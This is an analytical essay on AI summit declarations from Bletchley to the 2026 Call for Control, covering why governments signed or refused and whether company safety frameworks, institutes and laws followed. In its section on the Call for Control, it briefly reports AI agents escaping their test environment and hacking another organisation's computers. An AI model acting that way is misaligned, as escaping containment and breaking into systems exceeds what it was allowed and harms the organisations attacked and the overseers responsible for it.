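Suppose that, without a summit, 60 per cent of people approve of the government that keeps the rule and 45 per cent approve of the one that drops it. The gap, P₀, is 15 points. If the figures after signing are 62 and 57 per cent, the gap, P₁, is 5 points, and signing has spared the government a loss of 10 points. If P₁ were 25 points instead, signing would have made racing more damaging to the government's approval, as the research on hypocrites would suggest. If P₀ were close to zero, racing would carry almost no stigma for a declaration to remove.

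To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a real 10-point effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need about 785 people in each of the six groups, or roughly 4,700 in all. A 5-point effect would require four times as many. Researchers could run a second version in which critics accuse the government of hypocrisy and it replies by citing either the declaration or the rival. They should test chip controls and subsidies separately, since people may judge them differently.

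The experiment would show what people think once they know about a declaration, so researchers should first ask a separate sample whether they have heard of a real one. If only one voter in twenty had, an effect of 10 points among the informed would move national opinion by half a point. The study would also be worth repeating with legislators, officials and journalists, who are more likely to know about the summits but are hard to recruit in large numbers. With 800 split among the four groups needed to compare P₀ with P₁, researchers could reliably detect only effects of about 20 points or more.

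## Why did some governments refuse to sign?

The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration in Paris, China endorsed neither of the Seoul texts, and in September 2026 none of the three joined a new call for controls on frontier AI. These refusals are puzzling if signing has no drawbacks and improves a government's reputation, since every invited government should then sign. Perhaps the three governments thought signing would have drawbacks. But refusing is also only a statement, and a government may refuse in order to win approval from a different audience.

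### The American refusal in Paris

US Vice President JD Vance made four main points in his speech to the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He said that American AI would remain the world's gold standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that American AI would stay free of ideological bias, and that the administration would make AI a source of jobs. None of these points was about the declaration, and Vance instead criticized European laws already in force, such as the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and the data protection rules, which he thought hurt small firms most. He said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies.

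GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) describes Vance as placing innovation above regulation and international accords. This slightly overstates his position, because he asked for international regulatory regimes that foster AI "rather than strangles it", and said that America wanted to work with everyone present. A government with those views could still have signed a list of loose priorities. One possible reason for refusing, though Vance did not give it, is that the Paris priorities included avoiding market concentration. An American company in a dispute with a European regulator would not want its own government to have endorsed that goal.

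Vance had something to gain at home. His summit speech was his first major policy speech as vice president, Fortune (2025) noted, and he was on his way to a security conference in Munich. Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) describes him as using both events to show off President Trump's forceful new style of diplomacy. The Journal (2025) also linked the speech to Trump's "America First" outlook. A few weeks later Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed the speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift". But Richards was praising the speech, which Vance could have given even if he had signed.

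The United States does not appear to have lost anything by refusing to sign. Its dispute with Europe was over regulation, and signing would not have ended it.

### Britain's opposite complaint

The British government said it agreed with much of the Paris statement. But according to its spokesperson, the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions AI raises for national security. The government denied that it was trying to please Washington and pointed to agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity that it signed in Paris.

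Vance was worried about too much governance, whereas Britain's complaint, taken at face value, was that it refused to sign because the text had too little. Three days later, the government decided to put "security" in the name of its AI institute, which fits that explanation. But the explanation doesn't account for Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi text the following year, since that text was no clearer on global governance and relied largely on voluntary, industry-led measures for security.

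Britain also had reasons to stay close to the United States that no official gave at the time. Ritchie and colleagues consider Britain's international leverage limited because it lacks America's influence over the AI industry, the EU's large market and China's economic weight. Britain's claim to leadership in AI safety rests heavily on its institute, which needs American companies to let it test their models. Keeping that access probably mattered more to Britain than joining the 58 countries on the Paris list.

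### Did China refuse in Seoul?

China may not have refused to endorse the Seoul Declaration, since it may never have had the chance. The ten countries that endorsed the declaration were the members of the G7 group of rich democracies plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea. China would have found the text awkward anyway, because the leaders spoke of promoting democratic values.

The ministers' statement is a better test because countries well outside that circle endorsed it, including India, Indonesia and Kenya. It was also the most specific of the summit texts about a government's own duties. China did not endorse it and does not seem to have published a reason. It may have disliked the duties, or it may equally have disliked meeting under the chairmanship of two American allies while the United States was restricting its supply of chips. Ireland is also missing from the ministers' list,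 and nobody has suggested that it was protecting a race for frontier AI, so a missing name alone is poor evidence of an objection.

### New Delhi: harsher words and a signature

In New Delhi, the United States did nearly the opposite of what it had done in Paris. On the day Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI, the United States signed a bilateral declaration with India, promising to "pursue a global approach to AI that is unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to an AFP report in Free Malaysia Today. The next day it endorsed the main declaration, as did China and, according to Bhavsar, Britain.

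Vance refused to sign even though he had left room for international rules, while Kratsios's government signed even though he had ruled out global governance. Attitudes to global governance therefore do not predict signatures very well. The subject matter does not explain the difference either, since the Paris signatories and the New Delhi endorsers both wanted AI to use less energy and its benefits to reach everyone. But the New Delhi text differed in leaving nearly everything to voluntary initiatives.

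The Americans could also state their own views in the bilateral declaration, which made it easier to accept India's wording in the larger text. They had reason to be polite, because American technology companies were announcing deals in India that week and the Indian government expected more than $200 billion of investment over two years. Refusing to sign again would have annoyed India, and the text required nothing of the countries that signed it.

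India's government said it had held the declaration back for a day to get as many signatures as possible. Of everything the summit hosts did, this comes closest to ritual cooperation. But a host may also want many signatures as a basis for later work.

### A stronger text, without the leading AI powers

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during testing. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports, for example, that OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. On 21 September, during the UN General Assembly in New York, Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre responded with a joint appeal.

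*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains three demands. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026) reports that Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

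Twenty-two leaders signed the Call at its launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) also gives 20 countries. The number of leaders has led some people to count 22 countries. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, does so in the introduction to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026).

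The Call is not binding either. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call sets no thresholds, creates no agency and leaves the details to later negotiations. Its signatories did not ask anyone to slow down. Still, mandatory testing and international verification go well beyond anything governments had endorsed at a summit.

The United States, China, Britain, France, South Korea and India were all missing from the launch list. The last four were the only governments that had hosted an AI summit. Of the ten countries in the Seoul Declaration, only Australia, Canada, Germany and Singapore signed. Indifference probably doesn't explain France's absence, because Emmanuel Macron pressed for stronger controls at the UN the next day. The list remained open, and some governments may have needed more time.

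Most of the companies that would have to submit to the tests are American or Chinese. When the leaders of Iceland or Moldova signed, they were mainly asking other countries' companies to accept a burden. Some signatories, such as Canada and the United Arab Emirates, have AI ambitions, but none has an industry as large as America's. The split between signers and non-signers therefore partly follows where the leading companies are, and is not a reliable measure of who cares more about safety.

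Campaigners were not satisfied when governments signed. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of the German group AlgorithmWatch welcomed the intention but objected that a worldwide agreement would take years, while companies carried on as before. He wanted governments to enforce existing laws and threaten executives with prison. Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, wanted licensing, liability and a halt to the most dangerous work.

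### Britain stays out and drafts its own text

Britain's decision drew criticism from inside the governing party. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, called the signatories Britain's "natural allies" and urged Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, to sign. Jones said in Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* that Britain has special access to American models through its AI Security Institute, which is partly why the government "will want to remain in lock step with the United States". He thought Britain could sign anyway and then broker an agreement with Washington.

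This is the clearest case of a government facing some consequence for refusing, although Jones criticized it for staying off the list, not for competing. Burnham answered by presenting Britain as an "honest broker". He said he wanted a "sweet spot" between being a doom-monger and embracing AI with no further guardrails, and that he would assure Trump of this.

Over the next two months Britain made separate arrangements with two of the Call's signatories. In October it renewed a partnership with Canada that covers security standards, information-sharing and possible joint evaluations, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026). On 12 November British and Norwegian ministers agreed to share knowledge about the risks of advanced AI and to explore working together on computing infrastructure, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent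 on Artificial Intelligence*. Britain's refusal to sign the Call evidently did not deter Norway, which had written it, from cooperating.

On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was at a dangerous tipping point. He wants the G20, the group of the largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain chairs it in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and AI must serve the public. The first three are close to the Call, which the announcement does not mention.

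Burnham cannot have objected strongly to the Call's principles, since he proposed much the same ones ten weeks later. He may have balked at its firmer parts, since he did not say that testing should be mandatory or propose a new UN institution. He may also have preferred a forum where the United States and China both have seats, and where Britain would get the credit. That route is slower. The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham himself admitted the world could not wait that long.

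### What Washington agreed to instead

In September, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, a remark that Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts with Burnham's warning. Later that month, Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, yet his government made two agreements about AI risk within days of the speech.

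Senior American and Chinese officials met on 20 September and promised more talks on AI safety. After Trump met Xi Jinping later that week, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported. In the White House accord of 29 September, six technology companies promised internal controls and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary, and *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler 2026), a Brookings article, objects that companies remain free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight.

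The US government was willing to discuss the dangers of AI and even to make written promises, but it avoided a shared international standard that a third country could quote against American companies. This suggests that American officials thought such a standard might matter even without legal force.

### Did the leading powers sign only weak texts?

The table ranks the texts from least to most demanding. The ranking is a judgement about how much would change if governments and companies did everything in each text, and the order in the middle is debatable. Endorser counts are totals at launch and include organisations such as the EU.

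| Text | Main content | Endorsers | US | China | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi, 2026 | voluntary principles | 88 | yes | yes | yes |
| Paris, 2025 | broad priorities, such as sustainable AI and open markets | 60 | no | yes | no |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | an intention to share safety science | 11 | yes | no | yes |
| Bletchley, 2023 | cooperation on frontier risks and national risk-based policies | 29 | yes | yes | yes |
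| Seoul ministers, 2024 | a role for governments in managing frontier risks | 28 | yes | no | yes |
| Call for Control, 2026 | mandatory testing, incident reports, a possible international verifier | 21 | no | no | no |

All three powers endorsed the weakest text and none endorsed the strongest, which fits the theory of shallow agreement. The texts in between do not fit it, because the United States refused the weak Paris statement after accepting the more specific ministerial text in Seoul.

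The two weakest texts have by far the most endorsers, but this may only be because more countries were invited to those summits. The stronger Bletchley declaration was endorsed by a larger share of the countries attending. Britain hosted fewer than thirty countries and all of them endorsed it, whereas about a quarter of the countries in New Delhi did not endorse the declaration there.

### Weighing the explanations

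A change of leader accounts for part of the American record. Joe Biden's administration endorsed all three texts issued during its term, and Trump's endorsed only the weakest of the next three. Together, the change of president and the strength of the text fit all six American decisions, though with two explanations for so few decisions, the fit could easily be luck. They fit other countries' decisions less well. Keir Starmer was prime minister both when Britain refused to sign in Paris and when it signed in New Delhi, and Xi has led China throughout.

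Vance's speech fits well with the idea that the United States refused to sign in order to appeal to voters and business at home. This explanation does not depend on the declaration having any force, since refusing was another way of saying that America would not hold its companies back. Brunsson's theory allows for such competitive talk. But Labour had campaigned on regulating the most powerful models, so it is not obvious which British voters a refusal would have pleased.

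The remaining possibility is that declarations constrain governments a little. Britain's stated objections were to the content of the Paris text, which suggests that someone expected the content to matter. American officials accepted loose language in New Delhi but rejected demands for testing and verification seven months later. This evidence shows only that officials may have expected signing to constrain them somewhat, and they could have been wrong.

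The best predictor of whether Britain signed is whether the United States did. The two countries made the same choice every time, though they gave nearly opposite reasons in Paris. The match could still be a coincidence. If the two Seoul texts count as one occasion, each country refused on two of five occasions. Had Britain's two refusals fallen at random, they would have matched the American ones one time in ten.

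### Did the refusers compete harder?

If signing restrained governments, those that refused in Paris should have competed harder afterwards than those that signed. France and Britain make the fairest comparison, because they are similar in size and wealth and both want a leading place in AI, but France signed and Britain refused. Both governments went on building data centres and seeking investors, under plans they had made before the summit. If anything, France talked more than Britain about being in a race. The United States did far more than either, but it was already far ahead when it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, so refusing to sign in Paris cannot explain its lead. China signed in Paris and launched its "AI Plus" programme six months later.

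Governments that refused to sign do not all neglect safety either, and those with the same signing record can spend very different amounts on it. Britain and the United States have identical records, but the American institute that tests AI models receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press.

It is too soon to compare governments that signed the Call with those that did not. Only two of the leading competitors refused to sign in Paris, and one may have been following the other, so a small effect of signing on how hard governments compete would be impossible to detect, though a large effect should have shown up in France.

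## Did the declarations ever constrain what governments or companies did?

Even if signing did not immediately change how hard governments competed, a declaration might still constrain them over time by leading to public bodies, company promises and laws that outlast the summit. Two theories explain how this could happen even if the signatories were insincere. In counter-coupling, a promise relieves the pressure to act, but these theories predict that critics can use the promise to increase that pressure, as activists may do when they quote human rights treaties.

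### Aspirational talk

*Talk-action Dynamics* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2021) examines what companies say about their social and environmental responsibilities. It uses the term "aspirational talk" for descriptions that an organization's practices do not yet match. Such talk often looks like hypocrisy, but it may also lead to better practices.

They describe four kinds of aspirational talk, which can overlap or recur. In exploration, people try out ideas and nobody expects immediate action. In formulation, senior managers state an aim, usually in words vague enough for people with different views to support. In implementation, employees and outsiders begin to demand that the organization do what it said. In evaluation, the organization explains or excuses what it failed to do.

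Talk becomes binding mainly during implementation. A leader announces an aim, and journalists, campaigners or the organization's own staff notice that its practices fall short and quote the announcement back at it. The organization takes a first step to protect its reputation, which raises expectations of a second. Christensen and his co-authors call this "creeping commitment", a phrase from a study of financial institutions that adopted the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard of corporate responsibility. They also cite research on Irish food companies, where ambitious claims made people work harder because they were afraid of failing.

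A promise is most likely to constrain an organization when it is public, it comes from someone with authority to speak for the organization, and a critical audience is watching. Precision also matters, because vague wording helps an organization win support at first but later lets managers claim that they have already complied. Vague promises can still create pressure, however. The oil company BP's slogan "Beyond Petroleum" promised nothing definite, yet it attracted parodies and increased the pressure on BP to phase out fossil fuels.

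The effect can also wear off if organizations keep announcing new ambitions, because audiences may get bored and stop expecting any of them to matter. Christensen and colleagues call this "aspirational inflation", which is close to Floridi's later argument about AI declarations. Their article is mainly conceptual, and they do not claim the companies they cite are typical, so the article shows how talk can become binding but not how often it does.

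### Rhetorical entrapment

The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig developed a similar theory about states to explain why the European Union admitted countries in Central and Eastern Europe. During the Cold War, Western European leaders could safely say that their community was open to every European democracy, because the countries under communist rule could not join. After 1989 those countries asked to join, which would be expensive for some existing members.

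Supporters of enlargement had their own reasons for wanting it, but they argued from the community's principles and past promises. In 1991 Jacques Delors, president of the European Commission, complained about governments that made emotional speeches on Sunday and opposed trade concessions on Monday. Opponents could not reject the principle without damaging their standing as community members, a situation Schimmelfennig calls rhetorical entrapment. They still disliked enlargement but stopped opposing it openly, and it went ahead.

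In *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis* (Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2024), six scholars debate the limits of rhetorical action. Thomas Risse argues that nobody can entrap a government that rejects the legitimacy of the liberal international order or does not care about its reputation within it. Appeals to shared principles did not move Hungary and Türkiye when they held up Sweden's entry into NATO, so the other members had to strike deals with them. Sandra Lavenex points to organized hypocrisy within the EU, whose members profess human rights but depart from them in how they treat refugees from outside Europe.

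In his reply, Schimmelfennig says that entrapment depends on a strong community, whose members are committed to clear and consistent principles that cover the matter in dispute. He adds that governments under strong pressure from voters are harder to shame. He also notes that critics have long asked for direct evidence that entrapment caused a government to change its behaviour. Such evidence is hard to provide, because a government that has given in under pressure may look like one that has changed its mind.

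The table applies the conditions of both theories to the summits. Neither group of scholars wrote about AI, so the entries are inferences.

| Condition | Governments' declarations | Companies' Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| A public promise by someone with authority | yes | yes |
| Wording that makes a breach visible | rarely | in part, since each company had to publish a document by a set date |
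| An audience that checks and complains | a small one of experts and campaigners | the same people, plus safety staff inside the companies |
| A speaker who values that audience's good opinion | doubtful for the Trump administration | varies by company |
| Agreed principles that cover the disputed conduct | no, since the texts do not mention slowing down | yes, for models above a company's own risk threshold |

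If the theories are right, the summits should have constrained companies more than governments.

### Safety institutes that cannot give orders

The AI safety institutes are the most visible thing governments built in these years. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, counted seven jurisdictions with one by October 2024: Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada, France and the EU. They treat the British, American and Japanese institutes as the first wave. These three test advanced models, do research, help develop standards and work with counterparts abroad, but they have no regulatory powers.

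Governments gave the AI safety institutes modest funding. Britain had set aside about £100 million until 2030, the United States $10 million for 2024 and 2025, and Canada C$50 million. The EU's AI Office started with €46.5 million. It is the only one of the seven that can regulate, but that power comes from the EU's AI Act, not from any summit.

The British government began building its AI Safety Institute before it invited other countries to the Bletchley summit, whose declaration supposedly produced the institute. It announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, seven months before the summit, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November.

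The summits had more influence abroad. The US announced its institute the same month as the Bletchley summit, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues write that the British process before Bletchley heavily influenced all three institutes, and that governments used both of the first two summits to announce new ones. They don't explain why the model spread, but several governments set up bodies with similar names and tasks within about a year, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. A few might have done so even without the summits, once Britain had shown them how. Singapore mostly gave an existing research centre a new role.

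The institutes have no legal powers, so they depend on companies to give them access to models. At Bletchley, four leading developers agreed to allow testing of their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the British institute that access. The institute has since gained the special access to American models that Darren Jones mentioned, but companies can still refuse.

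The institutes then adapted to competition more than they changed it. The British and American governments both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. Neither closed its institute, which is some evidence that these bodies can outlast the enthusiasm that created them. The British one has probably grown a good deal. The Associated Press reported in 2026 that its budget was about eight times the American institute's $10 million a year. If that is right, it now gets in a year or two roughly what the government had originally set aside until 2030. Most of that growth must have come after ministers stopped emphasising the word "safety".

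The Bletchley summit also produced a scientific review of the risks, which Britain commissioned from an international group under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It was first titled the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* and later the *International AI Safety Report*. The British institute has housed its secretariat. The report probably would not exist in this form without the summits, but it summarizes research and binds nobody, and the organizers of the Paris summit gave it a back room.

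### Twelve frameworks out of twenty

The companies' promises at Seoul were much easier to check. Sixteen companies made them at first, and four more joined later. They agreed to assess risks throughout a model's development and use, to hold back models that were too risky by their own thresholds, and to say what they would do if a model reached one. Their safety frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025.

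Several companies published a safety policy within days of the deadline. By the following month twelve had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Nine months later the number was still twelve. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the other eight signatories had failed to honour the commitment. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also evaluates twelve policies.

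METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows no framework for six companies: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI from China, Inflection AI from the US, Mistral AI from France and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. IBM and Samsung have published documents about AI governance or safety that METR does not count as frameworks for severe risks.

The deadline evidently mattered to companies willing to meet it, but the others suffered very little for missing it. Mistral had no framework when the Paris summit opened, and President Macron used the summit to promote the company. The Emirati government later signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for mandatory testing, although the institute based in the Emirates had not kept its voluntary promise.

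Not all twelve frameworks resulted from Seoul, either. Anthropic had published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, before Bletchley, and others followed before the Seoul summit. The commitments mostly confirmed what these companies were already doing, and Downs and his co-authors would call that part of the agreement shallow. The agreement more plausibly influenced companies that published their first framework just as it was due.

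### Holding companies to their word

In an open letter in August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. The company had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without publishing details of its safety tests at the same time. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

Both theories predict this kind of pressure, in which parliamentarians used a company's own summit promise to criticize it. But their complaint was about when Google published information, which has little bearing on how fast it builds models. They also wrote to a company, although their own government had signed two declarations on frontier AI and then declined to regulate it. The companies' text was more useful for applying pressure than the declarations because it said more exactly what its signatories would do.

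Anthropic's policy shows both the effect and the limits of such a promise. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and stronger protection against misuse, because it could not rule out that the model had reached one of its danger thresholds. The written promise appears to have changed what the company did, at some cost, although it still released the model. In February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company cited collective action problems, meaning that one company's pause does little for safety if its rivals continue.

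The revised policy does not obviously breach what Anthropic agreed to at Seoul. Under the version of the commitments published by the UK government, a company's approach "may evolve" if the company publicly explains why, which Anthropic did. That clause is hard to reconcile with the promise not to develop a model whose risks a company cannot control, and a critic could argue that a company may change its methods but not abandon that promise. METR's policy director worried that giving up clear cut-off points would let the danger rise gradually without setting off an alarm. METR's *Published company policies* lists four further versions of the policy after February, so a reader needs to check the date to know what Anthropic has promised.

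Creeping commitment should make promises firmer over time. Here the company kept its promise when that meant adding security, but weakened it when keeping it might have meant stopping while competitors went ahead.

### The supporters' case

Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) make the best defence of the summits in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an Oxford policy memo published shortly before the Paris meeting. They argue that the first two summits succeeded because governments kept meeting. At Seoul, governments got companies to promise to present risk frameworks in Paris. Everyone knew it would be embarrassing to have nothing to show there, in front of heads of state and the press. On this account, the regular schedule of meetings put pressure on companies even though the declarations were weakly worded.

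According to the memo, the summits also gave safety teams more influence inside their companies. A chief executive who signs a safety commitment in front of world leaders gives the company's safety team something to cite when it asks for staff, time or a delay. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed usually lacked this kind of authority. The process reached companies in North America, Europe, China and the Middle East, and it was the only international forum dedicated to the most capable AI systems. A government or company that took these first steps could then be asked for more.

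Much of what happened later is compatible with this case. Velasco and colleagues warned that the summit series might lose focus as rival meetings multiplied and new hosts brought less expertise in AI safety. They recommended keeping advanced AI at the centre, retaining a small permanent staff, and meeting between summits to check progress on promises. The Paris and New Delhi hosts widened the agenda and set companies no comparable new deadline. Supporters can reasonably say that the method worked while governments used it. The number of frameworks fits this account, since it rose around a deadline and then stopped rising.

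The claim about safety teams is harder to assess, because the memo gives no example of a team that won an argument because of a summit. Its authors were well placed to hear of one, since they included Bengio and two people from Google DeepMind and had consulted organizers of the earlier summits. The same connections gave some of them a stake in the summit series. Interviewing a few safety staff about whether anyone had cited the Seoul commitments in a dispute over a release would tell us more than another count of published documents.

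### From promises to law

The supporters also say that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on the summit commitments. Zhang and colleagues go further, writing that company safety frameworks informed binding rules in the EU, California and New York. The rules, as they describe them, closely resemble the frameworks.

| | Seoul commitments (2024) | EU code (2025) | California's SB 53 (2025) | New York's RAISE Act (2025) |
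|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | publish one by the Paris summit | have one before putting a model on the market | publish one and follow it | publish one and follow it |
| Dangerous capabilities | company sets its own thresholds | tiers of risk, at least one beyond current models | explain tests and the precautions each threshold triggers | explain tests and safeguards in detail |
| Reporting of incidents | no deadline | 2 days for the gravest | 24 hours if death or serious injury may be imminent | 72 hours |
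| Force | none | voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the AI Act | in force since January 2026, fines of up to $1 million | from January 2027, fines of up to $3 million for repeat breaches |

Similar wording does not show that legislators took it from Seoul. In September 2023, Anthropic and METR had already described the basic scheme, in which companies name dangerous capabilities in advance, test for them, and apply stronger safeguards when a model has them. Holden Karnofsky called these "if-then commitments" and argued that voluntary versions could serve as prototypes for regulation. Legislators may have copied the earlier scheme directly, in which case the laws resemble the Seoul commitments because both came from it. The EU also began work on its AI Act in 2021, so it would have needed detailed rules for general-purpose models even if Britain had never held a summit.

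China endorsed neither of the Seoul declarations, but its official safety framework covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control, much the same dangers as the Western rules. In December 2024, seven months after Seoul, 17 Chinese companies made their own safety commitments through a state-backed industry alliance. They may have borrowed the idea, or people who study the same technology may draw up similar lists.

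The evidence of influence is strongest for the EU. It had endorsed both Seoul declarations, its code appeared only 14 months later, and Velasco and colleagues described the connection while officials were still drafting the code. The most likely effect on the American laws is indirect. The Seoul deadline helped get most of the best-known developers to publish frameworks, which made it easier for legislators to require them from large developers. Better evidence would be a drafter who cited Seoul, or a phrase that appears in the Seoul text and the law but not in the earlier company policies.

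The American laws are also weak evidence that declarations bind the governments that sign them, because California and New York signed nothing. The federal government signed at Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi, but it has no comprehensive AI law, and in December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state regulation of AI. Zhang and colleagues think that the state laws will generally survive the order unless Congress acts. These laws would not refute Floridi either, because he asked for evidence that declarations make binding agreements more likely, and the laws are not agreements between governments.

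California's law requires the developers it covers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a broken promise may now lead to a fine as well as bad press. But developers still write their own frameworks, and a company that removes a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did, seems free under these rules to follow the weaker version. A fine of $1 million is also small for a company that spends billions on data centres.

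### Did any of this slow the race?

None of these measures appears to have made a government give up a subsidy, a data centre or an export control. The institutes test models that companies have already decided to build. The laws require developers to look for dangers and report accidents, which may delay a release or make it safer, but they don't limit how capable a model may become or how much computing power a country may acquire. The sums are hard to compare, but the American institute's budget is tiny beside the $500 billion planned for Stargate.

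The declarations might still have slightly redirected competition in AI. A company that must test whether its models help with biological weapons may spend money on safeguards that it would otherwise have spent on faster development. A country with a good testing institute may try to compete on trustworthiness, as Switzerland hopes to do with its motto for the 2027 summit. Nobody has measured either effect. A fair test would compare how long similar companies take to release a model in places with and without testing rules, and whether they use any extra time to fix the problems the tests find.

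If a declaration had entrapped a government, the record would show someone quoting it back at that government, which would then drop or soften a competitive policy. There is no such case in the French, British or American record. The nearest is Andy Burnham's proposal for a Manchester Compact, which followed Jones's criticism of him for staying out of the Call for Control, but Britain had not signed that text. If the criticism influenced Burnham, it led him to propose another agreement.
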